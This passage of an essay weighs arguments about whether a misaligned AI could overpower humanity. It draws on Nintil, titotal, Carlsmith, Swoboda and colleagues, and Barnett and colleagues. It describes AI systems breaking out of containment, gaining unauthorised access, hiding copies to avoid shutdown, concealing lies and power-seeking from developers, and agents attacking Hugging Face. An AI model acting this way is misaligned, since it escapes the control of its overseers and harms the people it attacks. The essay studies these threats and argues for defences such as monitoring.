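Any AI would have limits. It couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead, for example, or learn what its evidence doesn't contain. But a limit would stop an AI from overpowering humanity only if it kept the AI's abilities below the level needed to do so. The existence of limits is therefore not enough to support the argument, on Tom's side, that an AI couldn't overpower humanity and so would be harmless.

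*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, examines how much danger an AI would pose without the abilities that critics find hardest to believe. It assumes that nanotechnology can do no more than biology does now, and that the AI can't keep redesigning itself, persuade people better than the best human con artist, or discover new science that would radically strengthen it. The AI still has its speed, its memory and a talent for plans too complicated for people to work out in time. The essay concludes that these abilities are enough to create plenty of risk.

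Nintil's scenarios are a good answer to anyone who thinks the case for AI risk collapses without miraculous technology, but they grant the AI a lot. Nintil defines AGI as an agent whose picture of the world is vastly more accurate than a person's wherever that matters in a contest over resources. Such accuracy could be worth more than many inventions in a conflict, and the limits on prediction give reason to doubt that an AI could achieve it. Nintil also assumes that the AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed. These assumptions serve the essay's purpose of examining what an AI could do separately from what it would want, but they mean that the scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely a hostile AI is.

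Nintil adds that the danger depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London might not do much more. Today's world is easier to exploit because strangers can rent computers almost anonymously and do business with people they have seen only on a screen, though people could change both of these conditions.

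titotal has made a longer case that AI probably won't overpower us. He says that an AI would have to be both willing and able to do it, and thinks that people often argue about the first condition and take the second for granted. The world already contains eight billion general intelligences, he points out, and none of them can conquer it. He expects every AI to have flaws, particularly at tasks its developers didn't build it for. Conquering the planet would also require trial and error, which people could notice. Rivals would add to the pressure, because an AI that waited for the perfect moment might lose its chance to a stronger AI with different aims. Some would therefore attack too early and alert everyone.

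A reader objected that developers will train AI systems in most of the skills needed for conquest, because companies want help with strategy, persuasion, engineering and computer security. The objection is a serious problem for titotal's argument about flaws, since running a multinational company has much more in common with taking power than playing chess does.

Another reader replied that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that each failed attack brings more monitoring, stricter rules and more money for safety research. The outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers. Suppose the first generation of AI has a 2% chance of overpowering humanity. If that chance stays the same for 50 generations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, but if it halves with each generation, the total never reaches 4%.

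Societies have sometimes responded to the dangers of a technology and sometimes failed to. Carlsmith mentions that countries have held back from cloning people, and that accidents led some to build far fewer nuclear power stations. But he notes that a scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions are still a problem. He doubts that warnings about AI would be enough. More capable systems will be better at judging which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. And if developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

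In 2021 Carlsmith listed breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access to resources among the warnings that should make us very worried. OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People contained that attack, which fits titotal's account. But OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, and a defence that depends on learning from each attack needs people to identify the attacker sooner.

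### Would the safeguards hold?

A more practical argument for safety is that people would have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from critics' statements in the media. People could decide not to build a superintelligence. If they did build one, they could keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it became dangerous.

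Swoboda and colleagues think that proposals for safeguards after a superintelligence exists are unpromising because such proposals "underestimate the capabilities of a superintelligence". They follow Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include planning and persuasion, so they expect a superintelligence to find its own resources. For example, it could make money in financial markets, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself where nobody could find them all.

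This reply partly assumes what it needs to prove. By definition, the AI is much better than people at hacking and persuasion, but it doesn't follow that this is enough for it to succeed. A locksmith may be far more skilled than anyone else and still be unable to get through a bricked-up doorway. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes an AI that is better than people from one that can do anything, and says that success also depends on the opposition, which may have capable AI of its own. Whether hidden copies could make a complete shutdown nearly impossible depends on how many suitable computers an AI could use without their owners noticing, which can't be worked out from the definition.

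The reply works better if it aims only to cast doubt on the conclusion of the argument it attacks, that people *can* prevent disaster by making the right decision at each point. For that, Swoboda and colleagues need only show that an AI might plausibly get round the safeguards, not that it would. Hackers or fraudsters already use each method in the reply with some success, so it would be rash to assume that a far better hacker would always fail.

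Their objection to relying on the first safeguard, not building a superintelligence, doesn't depend on the definition. For it to work, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then everyone capable of building it would have to hold back. Developers can't reliably predict which new abilities a model will have, and competition gives them a reason to play down the risk. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause developing their most powerful systems for six months, and none did.

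### Harm without defeat

An AI that people could always defeat might still do harm. Tom puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.64%. But he accepts Carlsmith's first four premises, so he also believes there is a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith compares that amount to about six Hurricane Katrinas. A 13.5% chance of losing a trillion dollars is an expected loss of $135 billion, which would justify a good deal of spending on prevention even if humanity were certain to survive.

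titotal doesn't claim that AI will be harmless either. In his more optimistic scenarios, people learn to control it partly because earlier systems do real damage, and he allows that the path to safety may include large amounts of destruction and death.

Carlsmith's estimates also exclude harm done by people using AI. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Such a system couldn't take over the world, because it has no plans of its own and couldn't overpower anybody, but someone could still use it to make a poison.

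### Power and hostile aims

Catastrophe may still be unlikely even if AI will be powerful. If AI were certain to win any conflict, Carlsmith's other estimates would put the total probability of catastrophe at 12.8%. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones were also 10% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 3.2%.

The usual argument linking ability to dangerous aims is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Whether an AI's goal is to make paperclips, cure a disease or win at chess, it has a reason to stay switched on and to acquire money and computers, even if it doesn't hate anyone. A more intelligent AI is more likely to notice that these things would help.

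Wanting some power doesn't imply wanting all of it. Most people want money because it helps with their other plans, but they don't try to collect all the money on Earth. titotal thinks the argument is strong only for an AI that wants as much as possible of one thing. If an AI's goal were to make a reasonable number of paperclips in a reasonable time, conquering the world would be an absurd way to achieve it. He expects training to favour AIs with limited goals like this, because plotting uses computing power and is a liability unless it succeeds. Carlsmith worries that training might teach AI systems when to hide their desire for power more than it removes that desire. Knowing how intelligent an AI is doesn't settle this disagreement.

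In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training gives developers much more influence over an AI's aims than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people with desires that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like raising a child. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too.

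Barnett and colleagues also say that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human rather than alien. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, plenty of people would be dangerous if they became far more powerful than everyone else, even if their aims weren't strange. Barnett and colleagues also have an interest in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by saying that their critics think its work will destroy the world. They wrote before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which makes it harder to rely on their claim that AI systems have steadily become easier to control, though attacking a company is still far from wanting to kill everyone.

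### When every defence looks pointless

Overrating intelligence can make people give up on defences that would work. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. People can test their ideas for making AI safe beforehand, but afterwards those ideas have to work on the first try, because an AI that wanted to kill us would succeed.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp break between AI systems that people can easily shut down and systems that can take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that level, able to resist control in some situations but not others, people will have time to see what goes wrong and correct it.

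An AI's power probably comes in degrees, but that doesn't mean people will have enough time to respond, or that an AI of intermediate power will behave as it would if it were stronger. The intermediate stage still matters for policy, because better security or faster detection can then decide whether an attack succeeds.

Someone who believes that AI is very powerful can still find defences useful. Suppose better monitoring would stop half of the takeovers that would otherwise succeed. Maria's probability for the fifth premise falls from 90% to 45%, which cuts her total from 11.6% to 5.8%. Tom's total falls from 0.64% to 0.32%. The monitoring removes 18 times as much risk by Maria's estimate as by Tom's, so she should be willing to pay much more for it. Monitoring is worthless only to someone who thinks the AI would win whatever people did.

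Nintil traces that attitude to what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. We can be fairly sure that a very intelligent system will achieve its goal even if we can't predict how, just as an amateur knows that a strong Go program will win but not which moves it will play. If an AI will always find a way, there seems to be little point in studying and blocking particular ways. Someone from the tenth century couldn't have thought of air conditioning, but Nintil argues that we know the laws of physics much better than that person did, so fewer such surprises are left. Even if we can't predict an AI's exact plan, we can predict some of what it would need. It would have to get computers and money, and eventually either give orders to people or build robots.

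Nintil therefore recommends investing in resilience, meaning a world that can withstand a hostile AI, as well as in giving AI the right aims, and suggests that resilience might be easier. Carlsmith's account of what an AI would need offers several places to start, such as the companies that rent out computers, the banks that would handle its money and the laboratories that would do its experiments. Tighter security there would also help against human criminals, so it would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile. A superintelligence might still get round all of these defences, but that is not a reason to leave them out, because they would stop some weaker AIs.
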